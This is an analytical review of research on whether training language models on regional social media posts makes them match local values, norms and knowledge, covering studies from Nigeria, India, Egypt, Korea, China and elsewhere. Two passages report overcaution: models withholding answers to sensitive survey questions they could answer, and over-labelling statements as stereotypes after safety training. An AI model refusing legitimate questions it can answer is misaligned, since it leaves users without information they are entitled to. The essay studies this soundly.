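Suppose liberals rate a politician 80 and conservatives rate her 20. A community with 90 per cent liberal tweets gets an estimate of 74, and one with 50 per cent gets 50. For every person or group being rated, the correct order of the communities is the order of their liberal shares, or the reverse. A model can therefore do well by learning how liberal its community is, which is again the contrast between two parties.

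Users of a regional model want to know what people in their region favour, so its task is closer to the ranking that produced 0.16. Training on the tweets did help with this, raising GPT-2's score from −0.23 to 0.16 with the same prompt. He and colleagues point out that some communities hardly mention certain people or groups, which leaves a model little to learn from. We would also expect a weak match if the true ratings are only rough estimates.

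The Yelp experiment shows another way that mixing different people's writing can hide their opinions. When Feldman and colleagues prompted a single model with "No vegetarian options", it wrote mostly favourable reviews, although real reviews with that phrase were mostly unfavourable. Training it on equal numbers of reviews for each star rating didn't fix this. The generated reviews closely matched the real ones only when the team trained five separate models, one for each rating. They think one-star and five-star reviewers are in effect separate linguistic populations.

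A model trained on all of a country's posts is more like the single Yelp model than the set of five. Current models are much better at following context, so a developer might not need a separate model for each opinion. But someone would still have to tell the model whose opinion to give, and posts rarely have a label like a star rating.

One encouraging example covers a whole country. Palakodety and colleagues, whose work Feldman and colleagues describe, trained BERT week by week on YouTube comments about India's 2019 election. The probabilities the model gave to parties and leaders in sentences such as "Vote for ___" broadly followed the opinion polls. This is a direct test of training on regional posts, but it covers only voting intentions during a campaign, when people name the parties constantly. It doesn't show that a model could learn Indian views on marriage or hospitality in the same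 way.

### Does Reddit change attitudes more than news?

The experiments on tweets don't show whether other text would have changed the models just as much. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, compared posts with news. They built six corpora of similar size, three from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and three from left-wing, non-political and right-wing Reddit communities. They continued pretraining GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a 2019 model trained to fill in missing words, on each corpus. The experiment varies politics and the kind of writing, but not region.

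The researchers measured attitudes with the political compass, an online test of 62 statements that gives a social and an economic score from −10 to 10. On the social scale, low scores are liberal and high scores conservative. They gave RoBERTa each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree" filling the blank.

The models generally moved left after training on left-wing text and right after training on right-wing text. Training on Reddit changed RoBERTa's social score more than training on news did (an average of 1.60 against 0.64), but changed its economic score less (0.61 against 0.90). Feng and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from the topics each source covers, since people on social media argue more about social questions and journalists often report on the economy.

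One large result makes the comparison weaker than these averages suggest. After training on left-wing Reddit, RoBERTa's social score fell by 6 points, from 2.97 to −3.03. If the Reddit average were the mean size of the changes from the three Reddit corpora, this change alone would make it at least 2. The published average is 1.60, so it must come from a different calculation, perhaps one in which shifts in opposite directions partly cancel. It may therefore not measure how strongly Reddit affects a model.

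Most of the other shifts were small. More text and more passes through it did not push RoBERTa to the extremes either. A model's starting attitudes seem fairly hard to change with further pretraining, at least in the amounts tested.

Further training can also change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to what the posts say about a group's attitudes. In the "brain rot" experiment, even the long, unpopular posts that Xing and colleagues used as a control raised Llama's score for openness from 52.5 to 69.9 and for extraversion from 26.4 to 44.3. Those posts did not come from an especially open or outgoing region. A team that saw the same increases after training Llama on Brazilian posts might wrongly conclude that the model had become more Brazilian. The team could check whether the increases were specific to Brazilian posts by training another copy on posts from Portugal.

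### Norms: recognising local hate speech

Research on hate speech comes closest to testing norms, because it involves classifying posts as acceptable or not. It also provides the best-controlled experiment on regional posts. In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) collected 2.2 billion tweets from users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria. They continued pretraining XLM-R, a multilingual model, on 198 million of these tweets. They chose that number to match XLM-T, an existing version of XLM-R trained on the same number of tweets in many languages.

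The team then trained each model to classify tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, using about 4,000 tweets that Nigerian annotators had labelled. In the most realistic test, each model ranked 29,999 random Nigerian tweets from most to least likely to be hateful. The team scored each ranking by its average precision, which is 100 if all the hateful tweets come first and about 0.16 if the order is random, because 0.16 per cent of the tweets were hateful.

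| Model | Text used in pretraining | Average precision on random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | General multilingual text | 22.1 |
| XLM-T | XLM-R plus 198 million multilingual tweets | 22.5 |
| XLM-R Naija | XLM-R plus news in Nigerian Pidgin | 19.1 |
| NaijaXLM-T | XLM-R plus 198 million Nigerian tweets | 33.1 |
| NaijaXLM-T, full version | XLM-R plus 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets | 33.7 |
| DeBERTaV3 | General English text | 29.7 |
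| BERTweet | English tweets | 34.0 |

Training on Nigerian tweets raised the score by 10.6 points more than training on the same number of multilingual tweets. The multilingual tweets barely improved on the original XLM-R, so exposure to tweets in general doesn't explain the gain. The random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets, but the model trained on Nigerian tweets also scored 5.7 points higher on a separate set of 1,965 tweets, about half of them hateful.

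Using eleven times as many Nigerian tweets added 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. If this held for other tasks, a company could get most of the benefit from a small sample of a country's posts. That would bear on whether collecting more posts is legally necessary, since a smaller sample intrudes on fewer people.

But the comparison does not isolate the effect of region, because the two sets of tweets also differ in language. About 77 per cent of Nigerian tweets are in English, so the Nigerian version had much more training on English tweets than XLM-T. BERTweet, which was trained on English tweets from anywhere, did as well as the Nigerian models. Tonneau and colleagues note that its training data may include some Nigerian tweets, and that its vocabulary was designed for social media from the start. A fair test of the effect of region would compare training on Nigerian tweets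 with training on the same number of English tweets from elsewhere.

The model pretrained on Nigerian tweets clearly beat BERTweet in one situation, when the team trained the classifiers only on labelled tweets chosen with a list of keywords. Those tweets covered a narrower range of hateful language. Pretraining on local posts may have taught the Nigerian model other ways in which Nigerians express hatred, so it depended less on the labelled tweets.

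The table also includes XLM-R Naija, a model trained on news in Nigerian Pidgin, which scored 14 points lower than the model trained on 198 million tweets. Meta needs evidence that compares posts with local journalism, but this comparison is weak because the team didn't match the amount of text and only about 8 per cent of the tweets contained Pidgin. A model trained on news in Nigerian English would have made a much fairer comparison.

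### Vocabulary or judgement?

A classifier can mislabel a tweet because it lacks the vocabulary or because its standards differ from those of local people. Some errors in the Nigerian study were plainly of the first kind. A version of XLM-T trained on American examples of hate speech flagged a Hausa greeting meaning "How are you" because it contains a word spelled like an antisemitic slur in English. Learning vocabulary is enough to correct that mistake. Recognising *mumu* as an insult likewise requires learning that it means "fool".

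Other cases require cultural knowledge. In Nigeria, "herdsmen" refers to the Fulani, an ethnic group, so a post attacking herdsmen can be an attack on that group. A reader who knew only the dictionary meaning would see a complaint about an occupation.

The test provides little evidence about norms, because Tonneau and colleagues told the annotators to apply detailed written guidelines strictly and not to rely on their own sense of what was acceptable. This makes sense when the purpose is to enforce a consistent rule, and all three annotators agreed on 90 per cent of the tweets. But a high score shows only that a model can apply the researchers' definition to Nigerian language, not that its judgements match Nigerians' views about which insults go too far.

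The labelled examples also mattered more than the pretraining. XLM-T's average precision on the random tweets was 0.6 after training on the American examples and 22.5 after training on the new Nigerian ones. That difference is about twice the gain from pretraining on Nigerian tweets. A few thousand labelled examples may therefore do more than millions of raw posts to make a model follow a local standard. Not all Nigerian labels worked as well. Training on a dataset limited to hatred of Fulani herdsmen gave a score of only 3.3, because the dataset had no examples of other kinds of hate, such as misogyny.

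In a later African study, the improvements are hard to credit to posts alone because the training data mixed them with news. Belay, Azime and colleagues (2025), in *AfroXLMR-Social*, continued pretraining a model on 3.56 million sentences in 14 African languages, about half of them from X. The average F1 score for detecting hate speech rose from 65.2 to 69.8, and scores for recognising sentiment and emotion rose by about 7 points each.

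The hate speech results don't show that posts caused the largest gains. The Xhosa score rose from 50.9 to 59.2, although all the Xhosa text came from news. The Swahili text came only from X, and the Swahili score fell slightly, from 91.5 to 91.2. Belay and colleagues trained one model on all the languages together, so posts in other languages could have helped with Xhosa. They could have settled this by training one copy of the model on the posts and another on the news, since their data keeps the two sources separate.

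Yoruba also accounts for much of the average gain. Its score rose by 24.5 points, from 53.4 to 77.9. Without Yoruba, the average gain is about 3.1 points across the other 13 languages, rather than 4.7. After further training on related tasks, the improved model scored only 54.8 on Yoruba, so the large increase may not be reliable.

The best evidence that pretraining text can change a model's judgement comes from Feng and colleagues, who also trained their versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. They used the same labelled examples for every version, so only the pretraining text differed. On hate speech against Black people, the model pretrained on left-wing Reddit scored 89.8 and the model pretrained on right-wing Reddit scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the left-wing model scored 85.1 and the right-wing model scored 86.9.

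In one example, the writer complained that the far right now included people who supported "race mixing with asians". The left-wing models classified this as hateful and the right-wing models did not. The sentence contains no obscure slang, so the right-wing models probably didn't fail for lack of vocabulary. A single example can't establish this, and the differences in the scores are small. The scores also don't fully match the paper's summary that right-wing models are better at recognising hatred of dominant groups such as men. The right-wing Reddit model scored 83.7 at recognising hate speech against men, the lowest of the four models.

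Approval is easier to observe than offence, because Reddit users vote on each other's posts. *The Language of Approval* (2025) compares models trained to predict positive feedback in a single Reddit community with a model trained on many. The local models did better in communities where people discussed distinctive subjects or told stories in a distinctive way. The general model did better where a community differed mainly in its choice of words, and in communities built around memes and images. These communities are not regions, but the result suggests that local training can help with more than slang. If it also held for countries, a country's posts would be more useful for predicting local approval where its people discuss different subjects from everyone else than where they discuss the same subjects in a different dialect.

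## Do models built for a region fit its culture better?

Most of the experiments on tweets used small models built for a single test. Developers have since released complete chat models for particular countries, and researchers can give these the same surveys and quizzes they give global models. In the most thorough comparison, *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal and colleagues tested six Indian models (Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra) and six global ones (GPT-4o, Mistral 3.1, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Aya).

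Four of the Indian models are global models that developers trained further for India. Gajendra and Airavata started from Llama 2, Aryabhatta from Gemma, and Sarvam-M from Mistral 3.1. Comparing each with its starting model is more informative than ranking all twelve, because the two share their original pretraining.

### The text behind the Indian models

Agarwal and colleagues checked the developers' technical reports to see what data the Indian models were trained on. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction datasets into Hindi or other Indian languages and added only a little original Hindi, such as 6,000 WikiHow articles. An Indian company seems to have pretrained Krutrim-2 from scratch, but Agarwal and colleagues don't say on what data. They don't describe the training text for Sarvam-M or Aryabhatta individually either, though they say that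 almost every Indian model relies on instruction data that is translated or tiny compared with its Western pretraining data.

The paper mentions no collection of Indian posts, so it tests regional training rather than regional posts and is only indirect evidence about Meta's claim. Translation also limits what these models could have learned about India, since a request to plan a Thanksgiving menu is still about Thanksgiving after it is translated into Hindi.

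### Values and opinions

Each model answered the cultural map's ten World Values Survey items 100 times, under ten different system prompts. When the questions were in English and didn't mention a country, the United States was closer to India on the map than any of the Indian models were. No model was in India's quadrant under any kind of prompt. Aryabhatta was about as traditional as India but closer to Western countries on self-expression. Gajendra was close to India on self-expression but closer to Western countries on traditional values.

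Sarvam-M did best among the Indian models, and under some prompts it was closer to India than the United States is. But Mistral 3.1, its starting model, was closer still, so the regional training doesn't explain Sarvam-M's result. Asking the models to answer as an average Indian moved the global models about 20 per cent closer to India and the Indian models only 6 per cent.

On the 94 questions where Indian and American opinion differ, Sarvam-M leaned towards the American answers by 22 per cent of the maximum possible. This was slightly more than Mistral, but far less than the 67 per cent on the question about military rule. Nanda and Krutrim-2 also leaned significantly towards American opinion. The other three Indian models were close to neutral.

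The lean is a difference between two similarities, and the similarities themselves tell a less familiar story.

| Starting model → Indian model | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to US opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 |

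All four Indian models (Gajendra, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Nanda) were closer to Indian opinion than the models they were built from. The similarity between the Indian and American publics on these questions is 0.48, so all four, including Nanda at 0.54, also matched Indian opinion better than Americans do. The paper's abstract says that an American respondent is a closer proxy for Indian values than any of the Indian models, which is true of the map but not of these scores.

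Even so, the gains probably don't come from learning about India, because the models also moved closer to the American public, which disagrees with the Indian public on these questions. Models would move closer to both publics if they spread their answers more evenly across the options, since an even spread partly matches any population. Gajendra, Airavata and Aryabhatta also scored only slightly above chance on the etiquette scenes below, which suggests that they were often unsure what to answer.

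### Customs and manners

The next table gives scores on CulturalBench (the quiz on customs) and NormAd (the test with short scenes about etiquette). Random guessing would score 25 per cent on CulturalBench and 33 per cent on NormAd.

| Starting model → Indian model | Indian customs | US customs | Indian scenes, country named | Indian scenes, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 | 36 → 37 | 39 → 39 |
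| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 | 36 → 36 | 39 → 41 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 | 48 → 38 | 64 → 42 |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 | 61 → 35 | 78 → 64 |

Only Aryabhatta scored higher than its starting model on Indian customs, and its score on American customs fell by more than its Indian score rose. Gajendra's loss amounts to five or six of the 46 Indian questions, and the other models' changes to between one and three. These results show no clear gain in knowledge from regional training. All twelve models scored higher on the American questions than on the Indian ones, but there were only 20 American questions, and they may have been easier.

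The largest change is Sarvam-M's fall from 61 to 35 per cent on the Indian scenes. In one of them, Emily passes the salt with only her left hand at a friend's house in India. Mistral correctly called this unacceptable, while Sarvam-M accepted it.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that regional training can erode a model's existing cultural competence. But Sarvam-M still scored 14 points below Mistral, and Aryabhatta 22 points below Gemma, on the version that requires no knowledge of India (last column). Aryabhatta lost more on this version than on the harder one, so it seems to have become worse at the task in general.

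Two features of the study could contribute to such a loss. It counted invalid answers as wrong, which penalises models that follow instructions badly. It also compared the Indian models with the chat versions of their starting models, although developers often begin from the raw pretrained version, so the two models in a pair may differ in the quality of all their instruction training. But these features can't fully explain Sarvam-M's loss, because its score on American scenes with only the country named rose slightly, from 56 to 60.

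### Help with writing

The writing study tested whether this matters to users. The 115 Indian participants each wrote about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and wrote an email asking their boss for leave. As they typed, those who had a model's help saw suggestions from GPT-4o, Sarvam-M, or Sarvam-M with a prompt that identified the user as Indian.

For foods and public figures, 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. They included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. GPT-4o's suggestions were similar. For festivals, Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose Indian Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on their own Independence Day.

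When the prompt identified the user as Indian, all of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were Indian. But it described them like a travel brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story", rather than the way someone who eats them every week would. Local social media posts might help with this, since people there write about their own dinners for others who eat the same food.

Essays written with Sarvam-M scored 0.575 for similarity to unassisted Indian essays, and those written with GPT-4o scored 0.559. The difference is statistically significant but small. The paper does not report how similar the unassisted essays are to each other, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between GPT-4o essays and unassisted Indian writing Sarvam-M closed.

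### Local-language text in other countries

An earlier study of Egypt is more favourable to regional training. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) matched 303 profiles of Egyptian respondents to the World Values Survey with 303 American profiles of the same sex, age, class, education and marital status. They asked each model to answer 30 of the survey's questions as each of these people, then compared its answers with the real ones. A model got full credit for giving the person's answer and, on questions with a scale, partial credit for a nearby one.

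The useful comparison is between Llama 2 and AceGPT, which is Llama 2 after further training on Arabic and English text.

| Respondents and prompt language | Llama 2 | AceGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptians, in Arabic | 44.7 | 49.5 |
| Egyptians, in English | 48.0 | 46.2 |
| Americans, in English | 63.9 | 54.6 |
| Americans, in Arabic | 62.3 | 51.1 |

AceGPT matched Egyptians better when the questions were in Arabic, but some of that gain may come from understanding the questions better. Averaged over both languages, its score rose by 1.5 points for Egyptians and fell by 10.3 for Americans. The gap between the two countries therefore narrowed from 16.8 points to 5.0 mainly because AceGPT's fit to Americans got worse. The average share of exact matches for Egyptians improved more, from 24.5 to 29.7 per cent, which is slightly above AceGPT's 27.7 per cent for Americans. The other three models fitted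 Americans better on both measures.

This evidence is about the mix of languages in training, not about social media posts. AlKhamissi and colleagues used prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, which they note Egyptians don't use in daily life. They expect prompts in Egyptian dialect to work better with a model trained on enough of it. Posts are relevant here because they are one of the few large written sources of dialect.

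The most positive result comes from Denmark. *DaKultur* (2025) had native speakers judge models' answers about Danish culture instead of using a multiple-choice test, and native Danish data raised the share they accepted from 14 to 42 per cent. However, a Dane might reject an answer because it is factually wrong, rude or in clumsy Danish, so the figure combines knowledge, norms and style.

A newer study, *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues, 2026), examined instruction data in local languages. The researchers gave models short statements and asked whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise each as a stereotype. This tests knowledge of what people in a country commonly say about others, without requiring the model to agree. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen3 further on general instructions in English, Dutch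 or Chinese.

The further training often helped. Qwen's F1 score for the Netherlands rose from 0.208 to 0.310 with one Dutch dataset, and Llama's for China rose from 0.359 to 0.404 with a Chinese one. But chatbots had translated or written much of the Dutch and Chinese text, so little of it came from local people. Llama's score for the United States also rose, from 0.272 to 0.401, after training on ordinary English conversations that a chatbot had generated. Llama is an American model, so these conversations are unlikely to have taught it much about American culture.

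Spliethöver and colleagues suspect that the extra training partly weakened the effect of the models' safety training. All the models labelled too many statements as stereotypes, perhaps because safety training had made them overly cautious, and further training of any kind might reduce this. To check, the team could train a model on the same amount of English text and test it on the Dutch task. Adding more Dutch text also didn't steadily improve the results. Llama's score for the Netherlands was 0.371 before training, 0.355 after 10,000 conversations, 0.391 after 200,000 and 0.381 after 400,000.

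### Do Chinese models resemble Chinese people?

Chinese models are a useful comparison because Chinese companies control their whole development and some of the models are among the strongest available. Some studies have found that they express different values from American models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such study, in which GPT-3.5 and Gemini gave individualist answers while two Chinese models gave collectivist ones. That study's only human comparison group was 30 Chinese university students, whom it treated as a stand-in for Westerners. It is therefore evidence that the models differed, but not that each resembled the public in its own country.

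Haslett and colleagues directly compared ten Chinese and ten American models. They gave the models a 36-item questionnaire on moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. They then compared the models' answers with those of about 1,000 people for the questionnaire and 5,000 for the survey questions.

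Chinese and American models were both closer to Americans than to Chinese people on both surveys. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by 0.30 on average, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the gap did not differ detectably between the two groups of models. But that questionnaire distinguishes Chinese people from Americans poorly, since the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese participants. The World Values Survey questions don't have this problem, and they are also more relevant to norms because they are about what behaviour is acceptable.

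Other recent comparisons found similar results. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models align very closely with the United States. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest model from the French company Mistral, and found that they were by far closest to the United States among the six countries it considered. When the prompts asked for French answers, the models' total distance from the United States also shrank, by 11.5 per cent. Measuring only the distance to France could easily have made this general shift look specific to France.

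Developers can influence a model's cultural fit through their choice of training text. Spliethöver and colleagues note that DeepSeek removed text reflecting specifically American views from DeepSeek-V2's training data, and that the model did worse on American tests as a result. A model that does worse on American tests does not necessarily do better on Chinese ones, as AceGPT's results for Egypt and the United States illustrate.

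The Re3Culture dataset extends the comparison to Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Yao and colleagues asked general models, regional models and models fine-tuned on cultural data to answer as members of each community. Answering this way brought all three kinds of model closer to the community's actual values, but random groups of its members were still considerably closer. The models' answers also varied less than people's do. They tended to match adults under 45 better than older adults, and in Singapore they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

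### Does speaking the language help?

Regional models are usually good at the local language, and their builders often present this as a step towards understanding the culture. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether language skill and cultural understanding go together. They prompted models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese to imagine surveying people on a topic, without naming a country. They then counted the share of imagined people in favour and checked whether topics popular in the imaginary survey were also popular in real ones. Danish and Dutch are good test cases because each is spoken mainly in one country.

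Among three sizes of Google's Gemma, the models with better language skills matched the public better in all four languages. Among three OpenAI models, this held only for English. There was no clear relationship in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the models with better language skills matched the public less well. With only three models in each family, one unusual model could change any of these results.

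A model's consistency predicted its match with public opinion much better than its language skills did. This is partly because random variation weakens any correlation. If two runs of the same survey correlate at *r*, a single run can't be expected to correlate with true public opinion at much more than √*r*. At *r* = 0.25, for example, the limit is about 0.5 even for a model with no bias. The highest match in the study was about 0.4, so some of the shortfall may be due to noise rather than foreign values.

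In Dutch, five of the six models resembled Americans more than they resembled speakers of the language. Three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. Noise doesn't explain why a model would be closer to Americans. Fluency in Dutch doesn't guarantee that a model will match Dutch opinion, although something about the Portuguese text or the Portuguese-speaking publics made a better match possible.

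Using a model in the local language has similarly uneven effects. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found few significant differences between the values that models expressed in English and in Chinese. Across seven countries in *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), models averaged 47.5 per cent for cultural sensitivity in both English and the local language. Scores were slightly higher in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and in English for Turkey, Korea, India and Japan.

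The paper suggests that travel writers and scholars explain non-European societies mostly in English. This fits the idea that people rarely state norms that everyone around them shares. A guide for foreigners will mention that nobody refuses the grandmother's dish, while the family's own posts may never do so. The differences were only a few points, though, and the paper calls the pattern suggestive.

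### A Korean model trained on platform text

The best example of a national model built on posts comes from Naver, which runs South Korea's largest web portal. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021) lists the training text for Naver's first large model, HyperCLOVA.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 273.6 | 49% |
| Online communities ("cafés") | 83.3 | 15% |
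| News | 73.8 | 13% |
| Comments | 41.1 | 7% |
| Questions and answers from users | 27.3 | 5% |
| Everything else | 62.7 | 11% |

Users therefore wrote about three quarters of the text. Without the blogs, which can be more like articles than posts, the share is 27 per cent.

Most tests of Korean culture cover the successor, HyperCLOVA X, but less is known about its training text. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) says about a third of the text is Korean but doesn't name the sources. Naver filtered out very short documents and those with too much hate speech, which may have removed many comments. The report says the model has a "deep understanding of the language and cultural nuances".

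HyperCLOVA X did well for its time on knowledge of Korea, but it was not clearly ahead of GPT-4. *KMMLU* (2024), a test based on Korean exams, includes questions that require knowledge specific to Korea. HyperCLOVA X answered 50.0 per cent of these correctly and GPT-4 answered 51.2 per cent. On the questions classed as cultural, HyperCLOVA X scored 47.9 per cent and GPT-4 scored 41.6 per cent. Local training text may therefore have helped most with culture in the narrow sense, although the two models differ in far more than their data.

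*KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares models' opinions with those of 6,174 Koreans who answered survey questions about current social issues, with an average of 219 responses to each question. A model's score on a question is the share of respondents who chose the same answer, so if 40 per cent agree with a statement and the model also agrees, it gets 0.40. Because respondents disagree, even a model that always picked the most popular answer would average only 0.45. The test also has 6,000 questions on common knowledge from the school curriculum.

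In Lee and colleagues' test, only two of the seven models reached the reference score on social opinions, and three reached it on knowledge. They single out one model with extensive Korean training for its outstanding results on knowledge, but not for its results on opinions. One of the researchers works at Naver's AI laboratory, so the test isn't fully independent of Naver.

Naver's newer results also concern knowledge. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) attributes the model's lead on Korean tests to carefully selected Korean data and training methods, and suggests that the model has internalised Korea's social and cultural context. One of its two culture tests is CLIcK, which *KLEAR* (2026) describes as 1,995 multiple-choice questions from official exams and educational materials, on subjects such as history, law and grammar. A model could answer these correctly and still break Korean norms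 of politeness towards older people.

Naver has come close to running an experiment that would separate the effect of social media posts from that of other local text. For *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (2022), its researchers trained separate models on blogs, cafés (online forums), news, comments and other parts of the HyperCLOVA collection. They tested how well each model learned a new task from examples in its prompt, but not what it had learned about Korean culture. The café and news collections are both Korean and similar in size, at 83 and 74 billion tokens. Asking those two models the same plainly worded questions about Korean manners would be a fairly direct test of whether posts teach norms that journalism doesn't.

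## Why can local knowledge in training text fail to reach a model's answers?

Suppose Naver's researchers ran that comparison and found that the model trained on forums learned more about Korean manners than the one trained on news. A chatbot that Naver built from the forum model might still give a dinner guest bad advice. Its later training might include little about Korea, its safety training might make it avoid the subject, or it might give the right rule when asked in Korean but not in English. Researchers have studied each of these problems, but not by adding or removing a region's posts in the training data. Their results are so far only indirect evidence about Meta's claim, though they help predict when more posts would change a model's answers.

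### Later training contains little culture

Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, measured how much of the text at each training stage relates to a culture. They used Command-A, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, to label 5.6 million items from ten public datasets. The labels cover facts and customs, moral or political attitudes, behaviour in a particular situation (such as choosing a gift for a wedding in Egypt), and stereotypes. A general label covers text that only touches on a culture, such as a maths problem about the cost of a wedding in rupees. Command-A labelled whole documents from the pretraining set, but only the user's side of the post-training examples.

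| Dataset | What it is for | Share with a cultural label |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Teaching a model to follow instructions | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Teaching a model to reason | 0.8% |
| ShareLM | Record of real conversations with chatbots | 23.9% |

The paper describes a consistent decline from one stage to the next, but the share of cultural items rises between Dolci and UltraFeedback. Their number falls from about 182,000 to 11,000 because UltraFeedback is much smaller. The comparison with ShareLM may matter more to users. About a quarter of what people said to chatbots in that collection had a cultural side, twice the share in Dolci.

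Much of the fall in cultural share after pretraining, from 65 per cent in CulturaX to 12 per cent in Dolci, comes from a change in the mix of subjects. Mathematics makes up 42 per cent of the Dolci sample and 89 per cent of OpenThoughts. Based on the paper's figures for each subject, Dolci's total would be about 35 per cent if every subject had the same cultural share as in CulturaX. The change in mix therefore explains a little over half of the fall. The rest occurs within subjects, such as the fall from 88 to 49 per cent in the humanities and arts. Some of this may only reflect length, since a long web page is more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request.

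The labels are rough. Three native speakers labelled 100 prompts in each of several languages, and Sahu and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On the culture labels, alpha ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Command-A's agreement with the human majority ranged from 0.11 in Traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. With labels this uncertain, the difference between 12 and 18 per cent means little, but the difference between 65 per cent and less than 1 is far too large to be a labelling problem, because OpenThoughts consists almost entirely of mathematics, science and code.

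### Would more culture in later training help?

The same team tried two remedies on Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. They first machine-translated 50,000 Dolci prompts into 66 other languages, producing 3.1 million examples. About 15 per cent of these had a cultural label.

In one experiment, researchers further trained an instruction-tuned version of Tiny Aya on the cultural examples alone. Its score rose by 0.2 points on NormAd, which uses short scenes to test etiquette, but fell by 0.8 on BLEnD, which tests everyday knowledge. Its mathematics score fell by 5.0.

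In the other, they trained the raw pretrained model on all 3.1 million examples, both with and without the labels attached as tags. The tags raised the NormAd score from 65.4 to 73.4 but lowered the BLEnD score from 30.0 to 29.0.

The results only partly support the claim in the paper's abstract that the tags improve performance on cultural benchmarks. The BLEnD scores show no gain in knowledge. On NormAd, the tagged version did better when the model answered immediately, but when it reasoned step by step first, the tagged version scored 64.7 and the untagged version 68.6. If the tags had taught the model more about manners, it should have kept its lead when it reasoned first, so the tags may mostly have changed how the model produced its answers. Each score also comes from a single run. Even if the gains are real, tags on text translated from English can't add facts about Algeria or Korea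 that the text never contained.

These results suggest that pretraining may be the wrong place to use regional posts. Pretraining data already has the most cultural content of any stage, and adding posts there would leave the later stages unchanged. Raw posts don't fit easily into those later stages either, because they aren't requests with good answers. Instruction data can be rich in cultural content when local people write it, as the 68 per cent share in the community-written Aya dataset shows.

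However, a shortage of culture in later training doesn't prove that a model forgets what it learned earlier. Sahu and colleagues say they don't know how much gets overwritten. Forgetting could explain why the Indian models lost points on Indian customs and etiquette after regional training, but they also got worse at tasks that need no knowledge of India. A developer could test for forgetting by asking a model the same questions before and after post-training. If the pretrained model correctly completes a sentence about the grandmother's dish and the finished chatbot gets it wrong, training on more posts wouldn't help.

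Social media posts look more useful for countries that share a language with a larger one. Of the Portuguese-language cultural documents in CulturaX that concern an identifiable place, 74 per cent are about Brazil and 11 per cent about Portugal. Among the German-language ones, 63 per cent are about Germany and 9 per cent about Austria. Posts from Portugal would supply local knowledge that another billion words of general Portuguese would mostly lack, although newspapers from Portugal might supply it as well.

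### Safety training may block an answer

A model may not answer a question about Egyptians' views on homosexuality because it lacks the information or because it has learned not to answer. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models for an "alignment veto", their term for the blocking of an answer that the model has the information to give. They used 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, a large survey of Arab countries, and asked about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 questions as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance.

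They scored each answer by its distance from the country's average:

Score = 1 − |model's answer − country's average| / (highest option − lowest option)

A refusal contains no answer to score, so the team looked at the probabilities the model gave to the numbered options just before it began to write. Suppose a model about to write "I cannot" gives options 1 to 4 probabilities of only 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.4 per cent. Rescaling these to add up to 100 gives 10, 20, 50 and 20 per cent, for an average answer of 2.8. If the country's average is 3.0, the refused answer scores 1 − 0.2/3, or about 0.93.

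On the sensitive questions, the answers that models held back scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers they gave. The held-back probabilities were also closer to the full spread of people's answers, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.259 compared with 0.320. These scores pool the two surveys. Models with full instruction training refused 23.9 per cent of the sensitive questions and 12.4 per cent of harmless ones, such as how important family is.

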